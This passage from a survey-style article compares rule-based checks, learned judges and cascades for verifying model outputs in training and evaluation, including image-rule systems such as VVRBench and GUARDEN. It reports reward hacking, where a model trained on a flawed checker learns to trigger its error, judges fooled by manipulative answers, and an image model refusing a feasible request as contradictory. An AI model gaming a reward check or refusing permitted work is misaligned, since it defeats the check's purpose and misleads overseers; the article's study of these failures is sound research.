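Huang and colleagues then tested how easily meaningless or manipulative answers could fool various judges. Judges that write out their reasoning before a verdict were often vulnerable, including some very large ones. xVerify, which gives its verdict directly, almost never accepted such answers, even in its half-billion-parameter version, so size doesn't explain the difference. When xVerify provided the reward for training, that reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. Written reasoning helped a judge apply unfamiliar rules in the crossed benchmark, but here it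 may have made judges easier to fool by giving the model being judged more to influence. The comparison can't confirm this, because xVerify was also trained on different data.

### Which errors do the most damage

Let r be the share of correct answers that a checker rejects and a the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If a correct answer earns 1 when the checker accepts it, its expected reward is 1 − r, while that of a wrong answer is a. The difference is

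J = 1 − r − a

Training methods that compare answers to the same question depend on this difference. In the analysis that Gupta and Joshi review, random errors only slow learning as long as J is positive, and the speed of learning is proportional to J. When J is zero, the reward contains no information about correctness, and when J is negative, training favours wrong answers.

Some models tolerate a lot of random error. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions (J = 0.2), compared with 75.9% after training without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed (J = 0.4), so the formula is an incomplete guide.

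A checker's error is much more dangerous when the model can trigger it reliably. Researchers modified an arithmetic checker to accept any answer containing a certain word, and the model trained with it reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% when trained with a correct checker. When the word worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. Thin unit tests can be harmless for a similar reason. On MBPP, they inflated the training reward by about eight points without changing accuracy on held-out tests, apparently because the model had no reliable way to write incorrect programs that passed.

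Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. The experiments support this, but 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

Both rule-based checks and learned judges can be too strict or too lenient. Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while judges that write text mostly err by accepting wrong ones. But unit tests often accept wrong programs, and one learned reward model rejected 39.2% of correct responses while accepting only 2.0% of wrong ones. In another study, a language model wrote tests to repair weak test suites, and 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

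### Selecting answers by a judge's score

A judge's errors can affect the result even when nobody trains on its verdicts. In Gozel's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote batches of eight programs for each of four small tasks. Half of each program's score came from unit tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, run through a common evaluation package as the package's documentation recommends. The two highest-scoring programs served as examples for the next batch, and twelve rounds produced 96 programs. Hidden tests played no part in the selection.

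On the interval task, 90 of the 96 programs in one run and 93 in another scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. All of them passed the visible tests, so only the judge's half of the score could distinguish them. By the last round, the average score was about 0.97, but programs passed only two thirds of the hidden tests. The judge cited the line that merged 1–2 with 3–4 as a reason for full marks.

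The gap was present from the first round. The generator and the judge probably both misread "touching", and selection preserved that error rather than finding a new weakness in the judge. With a cheaper judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, only 4 of the 96 programs scored well but failed, and every program in the last round was correct. When Gozel asked both judges to solve the task themselves, Haiku succeeded in all three attempts and Opus in one.

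One remedy is to have the judge write its own solution first and then compare each program with it. On the interval task, this eliminated high-scoring failures in both runs. On a duration-parsing task, their number rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75 because the judge's own solution was wrong. The other two tasks were so easy that the generator solved them from the start. Two informative tasks with two runs each are enough to show that this failure can happen, but too few to estimate how often. The two unjustified hidden tests did not affect the counts, since the same programs failed without them.

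### What each check costs

Most of the work in a rule-based check is writing and maintaining it. Someone has to anticipate the forms a valid answer can take, find where the check makes mistakes, and repair it when the task changes. Repairs can be cheap when the faults are known. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated procedure that repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60 in total. Running a check usually costs too little to matter, although large test suites can be an exception.

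A learned judge is quick to set up, but each item it checks costs money and takes time. Gozel's trials, in which the judges attempted the tasks, give a rough idea of prices in 2026. Averaged over twelve calls, each call cost about 0.25 pence with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.25 pence with Claude Opus 4.8. When Kariyappa and Suh had a model review each of its own responses before release, the median response time rose from 46.8 to 69.4 seconds. The combined checker that Huang and colleagues used in training added 25.7% to the running time, or roughly 500 processor-hours for a run of about three days on 32 processors.

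A judge also has to be checked against human labels. Suppose it catches about 90% of violations. To measure this rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

labelled violations. To measure it to within 2 points takes about 864. Showing that false alarms affect fewer than 1% of compliant items takes at least another 300 or so labels. At a minute per label, the smaller of these tests takes one person more than seven hours. A rule-based check needs labelled examples too, since Huang and colleagues could not have found the false rejections without them. But its behaviour stays the same until someone changes the code, whereas a hosted judge can change without notice, as *HALLMARK* found.

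### The cost of a cascade

A cascade runs the cheap check on every item and sends only some items to the judge. Let c be the cost of the check, j the cost of the judge, and s the share of items passed on. Every item costs c, and a share s of them costs a further j, so on average

cost per item = c + s × j

This is less than the cost of judging everything if s < 1 − c/j. When c is tiny, the cascade saves almost the full cost of judging the items that don't reach the judge.

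If the judge reviews rejected answers, s depends on how often the model is right. Suppose the model solves 60% of the problems and the rule accepts 93% of correct answers and no wrong ones. The rule then accepts 0.6 × 0.93 = 55.8% of all answers and passes on 44.2%. With Gozel's prices and a negligible cost for the check, a million answers cost:

| Judge | Judge every answer | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
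| Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.25 pence per call | £2,500 | £1,105 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 1.25 pence per call | £12,500 | £5,525 |

If writing the rule costs £2,000, it saves that much after about 290,000 answers with the expensive judge and 1.4 million with the cheap one. For a smaller job, using the judge alone would cost less, provided it is accurate enough. The saving also shrinks when the model is usually wrong. If the model solves only 20% of the problems, the rule leaves 81% of the answers for the judge. These prices are for short programming tasks. Long documents would cost more, but a different price per call changes both columns in the same proportion.

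The same formula gives the average delay if c and j are in seconds. Items that go to the judge still wait for both stages.

### How much a program can cover

A cascade helps only where a program can test the requirement, and many requirements are only partly testable. If a telephone agent may send a text message only after the caller agrees, a program can confirm that the agent sent the message to the right number, but a person or model has to judge whether the caller agreed.

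*MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests language models that answer telephone calls for businesses and public services. It contains 490 scenarios in seven languages, and the models' instructions typically run to about 30,000 characters. Code can check 2,249 (58%) of the conditions for the tasks themselves, and the other 1,621 need a judge.

The share that code can check falls to about 40% if we also count the quality of the conversation. A judge rates up to four aspects of this in each call, such as whether the model remembers what the caller has told it. Both figures describe scenarios that a language model wrote and the researchers reviewed, not real calls, and dividing the requirements differently could raise or lower them. The list of conditions was also incomplete. For each model tested, a judge reported between 162 and 1,051 further rule violations, which did not count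 towards the scores.

A program can also fail to reach a verdict on a requirement it is meant to cover. If an answer checker cannot interpret an expression, the accurate result is "undecided". Many checkers report "wrong" instead, which rejects correct answers that they could not interpret. The low acceptance rates on general science suggest that this could matter a lot where answers take many forms.

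### What a combination can repair

If a judge reviews only the answers that a rule rejects, an answer passes when either of them accepts it. The judge can then correct the rule's false rejections, but it cannot catch the rule's false acceptances, and it adds some of its own. If the judge reviews only the answers that the rule accepts, an answer passes only when both accept it. The judge can then catch the rule's false acceptances but cannot correct its false rejections.

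Running the judge before the rule would not change the final verdicts in either arrangement, as long as the judge and the rule each give the same verdict on each item. It would only require more judge calls, because the judge would have to evaluate every item. Accuracy depends on whether an answer must pass one check or both.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the first arrangement, which they call appeals, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. A small language model rechecked answers that a rule had rejected. They compared appeals with several other sources of reward for four models, by average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

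| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.3% | 45.2% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| Rule | 31.6% | 50.8% | 15.9% | 41.1% |
| Judge | 27.0% | 49.6% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Rule with appeals | 30.1% | 51.2% | 14.1% | 39.3% |
| Appeals with corrected training | 33.7% | 53.2% | 17.3% | 43.1% |

Simple appeals beat the rule for only one of the four models, whereas Huang and colleagues found a clear gain from the same arrangement. The quality of the judge may explain the difference. Gupta and Joshi use two sets of error rates from Cai and colleagues' study. On one mathematics test, the rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If the rule's errors and the model's errors are independent,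 the combinations perform as follows.

| Arrangement | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Judge alone | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| Either may accept (appeals) | 1.7% | 33.6% | 0.65 |
| Both must accept | 24.9% | 0% | 0.75 |

Appeals eliminate most false rejections here but reduce J, because the judge accepts a third of the wrong answers. They would raise J only if the judge accepted fewer than about 9% of wrong answers. The combined checkers in Huang and colleagues' study accepted very few wrong answers.

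Cai and colleagues got their best results by changing how training uses the verdicts. Suppose the rule rejects 10% of correct answers. The judge can estimate this share by rechecking a random sample of rejections. Each accepted answer then gets a weight of +0.1 and each rejected answer −0.9. Among ten correct answers, nine get +0.1 and one gets −0.9, so their weights cancel out. The wrong answers still have a weight of −0.9, and the model learns by avoiding them.

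The cancellation works only on average. If the rule always rejects a particular form of correct answer, every answer in that form gets −0.9. The correction still raised average accuracy from 17.6% to 31.9% in a test where the error rate depended on the answer's form. But Gupta and Joshi report that it failed in another study, where the reference answers were wrong in ways that matched the model's mistakes.

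MTVA-Bench gives code and two judges separate parts of the grading. Code compares the agent's actions with the required ones, including the values the agent entered and the order of its steps. One judge decides matters such as whether the caller gave consent, and the other rates the conversation without being shown the task. The first judge receives the facts that the code established but not its verdicts, and cannot change them. Each judgment must cite a message or action in the record, and code confirms that the cited item exists.

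This prevents a persuasive conversation from concealing a failed booking. It cannot correct a scenario that lists the wrong action as required, because the judge cannot overrule the code. The code also cannot detect when a judge has misunderstood a message that it cites correctly. Mishra and colleagues tested the judges on nine pairs of calls that differed in one fault, and the judges responded to the fault each time. The researchers have not yet compared the judges with human raters who don't know which model handled the call.

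Such a comparison would matter because GPT-5.6 Sol came fifth of the seven models on the conditions that code checks but first on those that a judge decides. It may be better at obtaining consent than at entering the right values. But it also wrote the scenarios, including the conditions for the judge, and these may have favoured its own way of handling a call.

No way of combining two checkers corrects an error they share. In Gozel's interval task, full marks required approval from both the tests and the judge, and the flawed program got both. Combining checks helps most when they fail for different reasons. For example, Kariyappa and Suh found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewing its own drafts, often approved refusals that quoted the phrase they were supposed to keep secret. A simple text search would have found the phrase.

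## Rule-based checks on images and video

A program can find a forbidden phrase in text by matching characters. An image file holds only colour values, so a program can't apply a rule such as "no ladders in front of the exit" until something has found the ladders and the exit. Rule-based checks on images therefore start with a perception step, usually a learned model, that turns the pixels into facts about objects, positions and states. A program then evaluates the rule on those facts.

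*Imag-Eval* (2026), a method for testing image generators, stores requests in a form that a program can check. A request for five blue apples becomes a record with an object, a count and a colour, and "apple under table" becomes a list of three items. The program compares these exactly with what the perception step reports. But if the image contains six apples and the perception step misses one, the program will approve the image.

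### From wrong facts to wrong verdicts

Suppose a rule needs five facts, and the perception step gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all five are right with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

Errors are often related, though. Poor light can cause errors in several facts at once, and a detector (a model that finds and labels objects) that misses an object will get every fact about it wrong. If all the errors fall on the same 5% of images, all five facts are right in 95% of images. In the worst case, no two errors fall on the same image, and all five facts are right in 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 75% of images. The figure for independent errors is close to this worst case.

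Misreading a fact does not always produce a wrong verdict. If a violation requires all five conditions and two of them are false, misreading one of those two does not change the verdict. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct verdict is as follows.

| Conditions that really hold | A violation needs all five | Any one is a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | almost 100% | 77.4% |
| One | almost 100% | 95.9% |
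| Four | 95.9% | almost 100% |
| Five | 77.4% | almost 100% |

With the five prohibitions in the right-hand column, the program would wrongly flag about 23% of images that comply with all five. If 1% of images broke one prohibition, only about 4% of flags would be correct. Errors matter most near a rule's boundary, where COCOLogic-V2's detector-based classifiers did much worse than classifiers given true labels.

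Checking a video requires many more facts than checking an image. If a model locates a ball correctly in 99% of frames and its errors are independent, it gets 60 frames in a row right only 55% of the time. A program can correct some errors by ignoring changes that last a single frame, because real balls don't vanish for a thirtieth of a second. But it would then miss the fault in a generated video where the ball does vanish for one frame.

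### Scenes that simple code can read

Perception is much easier when ordinary code can recognise everything in a scene. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) ask image generators for circles, squares and triangles in eight colours on a plain background. A typical prompt describes a purple circle below a yellow square. The program that checks the result (the verifier) contains no learned model.

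The verifier sorts pixels into colours by fixed thresholds, treats each connected region of one colour as an object, and classifies each object's shape from measurements of its outline. It then compares counts, positions, sizes or distances. For "left of", it compares the average horizontal positions of the two groups and requires a minimum separation. An image passes only if it meets every requirement and contains no other coloured objects.

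Requirements chosen at random could contradict one another. For example, any two of "A contains B", "B contains C" and "C contains A" can be true together, but not all three. Li and colleagues avoid this by starting with a scene, listing what is true of it, and choosing the requirements from that list. They also draw the scene, which proves that the task is possible, and keep the task only if the verifier accepts the drawing and then rejects it when they change one requirement. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image nevertheless refused to draw nine red squares in one column but not all in one row, and its reply described the request as contradictory.

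The resulting benchmark, VVRBench, has 10,000 tasks. GPT-Image-2 solved 86.9% of them, and the best open model, FLUX.2-dev, solved 19.2%. On 720 harder tasks, the best model, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, solved 21.4%. The requirements fall into 46 types in five families, and pass rates on the harder tasks differ greatly between them.

| Family | Requirement | GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst | Average of seven models |
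|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | An object has the requested colour | 99% | 98% |
| Cardinality | A group has an exact number of objects | 81% | 65% |
| Cardinality | Two groups have the same number of objects | 56% | 31% |
| Cardinality | One group has a set multiple of another's number | 58% | 33% |
| Spatial | All of one group is left of all of another | 88% | 76% |
| Size | All objects in the named groups are the same size | 74% | 47% |
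| Topology | One object is inside another | 95% | 92% |
| Topology | Each object is inside a different object of another group | 92% | 62% |
| Topology | Each object contains a different object of another group | 27% | 34% |

The generators usually satisfied requirements on single objects and pairs, but often failed when a requirement linked whole groups.

### Generator errors and verifier errors

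An image can fail because the generator drew it wrongly or because the verifier misread it. To measure the verifier's errors, Li and colleagues had annotators label images that each tested one requirement. The verifier agreed with 89.4% of 508 clear labels. Agreement rose to 94.7% after the researchers adjusted the verifier, but this figure is optimistic because they adjusted and tested it on the same labels.

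The images in this audit came from weaker generators, whose blurred and misshapen objects are hard to classify. The verifier must be making fewer errors on clean images. The task with the purple circle involves nine checks, and if each were independently wrong 5.3% of the time, a flawless image would pass only 61% of the time. Yet GPT-Image-2 passed 97.7% of the easiest fifth of VVRBench, which includes tasks of this size, so the verifier wrongly rejected at most 2.3% of GPT-Image-2's images there. This result doesn't limit how many false acceptances the verifier could make, or how many errors it could make in crowded scenes.

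The last two rows of the table describe similar arrangements from opposite sides, but GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst passed 92% of one and 27% of the other. The groups may have been larger in the second kind of task, the generator may handle its wording badly, or the verifier may misjudge it. Human labels for these images would show which.

### Training on shapes, testing on natural prompts

A reliable verifier can also supply the reward in training. Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on easy tasks with coloured shapes, giving partial credit for images that nearly met a requirement. Accuracy on VVRBench rose from 2.8% to 28.3%, and to 46.6% when the training tasks were as hard as the benchmark's.

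Training on the easy tasks also improved the model's pictures of ordinary objects. Its score on GenEval, which uses a detector, rose from 0.616 to 0.729, mainly because of better positions and counts. On GenEval 2, which uses a vision-language judge, the score rose only from 0.237 to 0.268. The two tests differ in both prompts and judges, so the cause of the smaller gain is unclear.

Human annotators gave more direct evidence of transfer. For 160 prompts unrelated to the training shapes, they preferred the trained model's image in 71.6% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 65.9 to 77.1%). Style got somewhat worse, since the trained model drew a vase as a flat shape without shading. Li and colleagues trained only one generator with one algorithm, and they leave rules about motion in video to future work.

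### Turning written safety rules into programs

Kitchens and building sites are much harder to read than coloured shapes. Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, describe GUARDEN, a system that applies written safety rules to realistic images. A language model first splits a rule into smaller conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not". It continues until each condition concerns the state of one object or a relation between two. A second prompt scores each split and suggests corrections. The core of a New York rule on exit routes becomes

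violation = obstruction(x) and inside(x, corridor) and not permitted_projection(x)

For an air conditioner that sticks out into a corridor, the first two conditions are true and the exception does not apply, so the program reports a violation.

GUARDEN uses a vision-language model to list the objects to look for in each image. A detector, a text reader and a depth estimator locate them, and fixed formulas determine relations such as "inside" from overlap and depth. The vision-language model still judges states such as "dirty". If the detector has low confidence in an object, the vision-language model suggests another name for it, and GUARDEN stores any name that works.

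Kim and colleagues tested GUARDEN on generated images in four fields. They took cases from food inspections, building violations and rulings on British advertisements, and invented others under Meta's content rules. In the first three fields, they made controlled negatives by editing the detail that broke the rule.

The embedding baseline, SafeCLIP, compares an image's vector with descriptions of the rules. If the similarity is high enough, SafeCLIP adds a safety warning to the prompt of a vision-language model. That model gives the verdict, so SafeCLIP is not a pure embedding judge. Direct prompting gives the vision-language model the image and the rules. All the systems below used the same model, Gemma 4 26B, and the scores are F1.

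| Field | Direct prompting | SafeCLIP | GUARDEN, conditions judged from the raw image | Full GUARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 45.4 | 81.6 | 75.9 | 84.4 |
| Construction | 78.6 | 84.2 | 80.5 | 86.4 |
| Platform content | 26.6 | 53.5 | 64.7 | 69.0 |
| Advertising | 57.1 | 55.2 | 53.4 | 74.9 |
| Average | 51.9 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 78.7 |

Splitting the rule into conditions and asking the vision-language model about each one accounts for about 17 of the 27 points that GUARDEN gains over direct prompting. The perception tools and geometric formulas account for the other 10. Using a stronger model did not close the gap, since Gemini 3.0 Pro, the best of eight other models prompted directly, averaged 66.6.

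GUARDEN's advantage over SafeCLIP is large for platform content and advertising but only two or three points in the other fields. In food safety, it is smaller than the variation between GUARDEN's runs. On a separate benchmark with a simple list of categories instead of complex rules, GUARDEN scored 71.1 and its closest competitor, which also splits rules into conditions, scored 70.8.

GUARDEN also raised fewer false alarms than direct prompting. When Kim and colleagues paired images with platform rules that did not apply to them, direct prompting reported a violation for 12.1% of pairs and GUARDEN for 2.0%. If GUARDEN kept that rate and its true-positive rate of 70% in actual use, and 1% of pairs were violations, about a quarter of its flags would be correct. On one rule, about graphic violence, GUARDEN had a higher false-alarm rate than direct prompting (8.2% versus 2.8%).

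GUARDEN needs an estimated 8.6 to 11.6 seconds per image, even if it runs as many steps as possible in parallel. It also uses about 9,000 to 16,000 tokens and makes 7 to 17 calls to perception tools. Kim and colleagues measured resource use only for GUARDEN. Direct prompting needs no perception tools, and SafeCLIP adds only a comparison of vectors, so both should need much less compute. A platform could reduce its compute use with a cascade that sends only doubtful images to GUARDEN.

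### Testing image generators with detectors

*GenEval* (2023) introduced a widely used test of image generators. The test covers six kinds of request, including counts, colours and positions, and uses a detector called Mask2Former to find the objects. Li and colleagues report that GenEval 2 replaced the detector because its scores had diverged from human judgments on stronger generators.

*EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for making images follow complex prompts, had GPT-5.5 review 227 of the method's images that GenEval had rejected. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them (83.7%) to be correct. This review doesn't replace human labeling, and it left out the images that GenEval had accepted, so it doesn't give an overall error rate. But if GPT-5.5 is even roughly right, many of GenEval's rejections are now mistakes.

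Developers can also adapt to the checker. *Lens* (2026), which presents an image generator, includes instructions for rewriting each test prompt so that GenEval can easily verify the picture. A higher score may then come partly from layouts that suit GenEval's detector.

*Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests 22 generators on 1,200 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair describe the same layout, one from the viewer's position and the other from the position of an object in the scene. For example, if a person faces the viewer, "on the left of the picture" and "on the person's right" mean the same place. Two detection models find the objects, a third model estimates depth, and a vision-language model judges which way the objects face. The researchers tested this checker against human annotations, and experts audited a tenth of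 the prompt pairs.

The generators succeeded on 26.5% of prompts from the viewer's position and 15.4% of prompts from the object's. The checker's errors are unlikely to have created this gap. If its error rates are the same for both kinds of prompt, they shrink the gap by multiplying it by J = 1 − r − a, just as they shrink the difference in reward between correct and wrong answers. The individual scores are less certain. Gu and colleagues excluded objects whose direction an automatic judge could not read consistently, which makes the checker more reliable but reduces the range of objects covered.

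Scores based on a modern detector can still agree poorly with human ratings. *SANEval* (2026) uses a detector that can search for objects outside a fixed list, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.104 with average human ratings. Rounding those averages gave a higher correlation, so the result also depends on how researchers combine the ratings.

Human labellers also need precise definitions. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), labellers at first disagreed about some colours and counts. Under the study's labelling rules, a colour must belong to the object, not to its plate or stand, and partly hidden objects count. The detector uses one confidence threshold to decide whether an object is present and another for counting.

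### Three sources of facts

A simulator's state includes the position of every object. GridWM-Judge used this state to confirm success or failure, and its judges did better with written facts than with frames. Photographs have no simulator state, so checking them requires detectors, questions to a vision-language model, or both.

*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports scores from questions that can depend on one another. For example, an answer about a dog's colour earns credit only if the picture contains a dog. The study calculates the scores separately with two vision-language models, which shows how much a result depends on the choice of judge.

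| Source | Coverage | Set-up effort | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator state | Simulated scenes, and only the variables the simulator records | High, because someone has to build the simulated world | The facts are exact, but the rule may be wrong or the simulation unrealistic |
| Object detectors | Objects the detector can name, with their counts and positions | Moderate, because names, thresholds and formulas need testing | In GUARDEN, about 5 to 20% of first searches for visible objects failed |
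| Questions to a vision-language model | Almost anything a question can describe | Low, because someone only has to write the questions | Hard to predict; in GUARDEN, judging conditions from the raw image cost about ten F1 points |

The figures for GUARDEN come from its own benchmark and could differ with another detector or model. *SpatialReward* (2026) claims that detectors and text readers are far more accurate than vision-language judges, whereas the *EPIC* review favours a vision-language model over GenEval's older detector. Both could be right, because the detectors differ.

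*SpatialReward* also shows how an embedding judge can be useful inside a rule-based check. It crops each object that the detector finds and uses CLIP to compare the crop with descriptions of that object in different colours. CLIP is unreliable at matching colours to objects in a whole scene, but each crop contains mainly one object. The program then uses the detector's boxes to match each colour to its object.

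### Vague standards and missing facts

A program needs a definite boundary, and many rules don't supply one. Kim and colleagues had three language models classify the errors that GUARDEN made when it converted advertising rules into conditions. The models classified 86% of these errors as conditions with vague terms such as "large" or "many". Li and colleagues had the same problem with coloured shapes. They used 3,947 human decisions to set boundaries for terms such as "touching" and "larger than", but found no stable boundary for when an object is simply large, so their benchmark only compares the sizes of objects with each other.

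Exceptions are easy to encode when the rule states them, as the "not" in the corridor rule shows. But the language model that converts the rule can leave out a condition. For one advertising rule, restoring a missing condition raised F1 from 1.3 to 100. The program omits exceptions that exist only in past decisions or an inspector's judgment. When Kim and colleagues gave GUARDEN similar past cases as references, its scores rose by only 0.8 to 2.4 points.

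Other facts are not in the image. Since 2022, a British rule has prohibited gambling advertisements that appeal strongly to children, with an exception if the advertiser has taken mitigating steps. GUARDEN represents this exception as a property of the advertisement, but steps such as restricting who receives it are not visible in the picture. New York requires no-smoking signs at building sites, and a photograph without a sign may only mean that the sign was outside the frame. A better detector would not help in either case, and the program should return "undecided" until someone supplies the missing fact.
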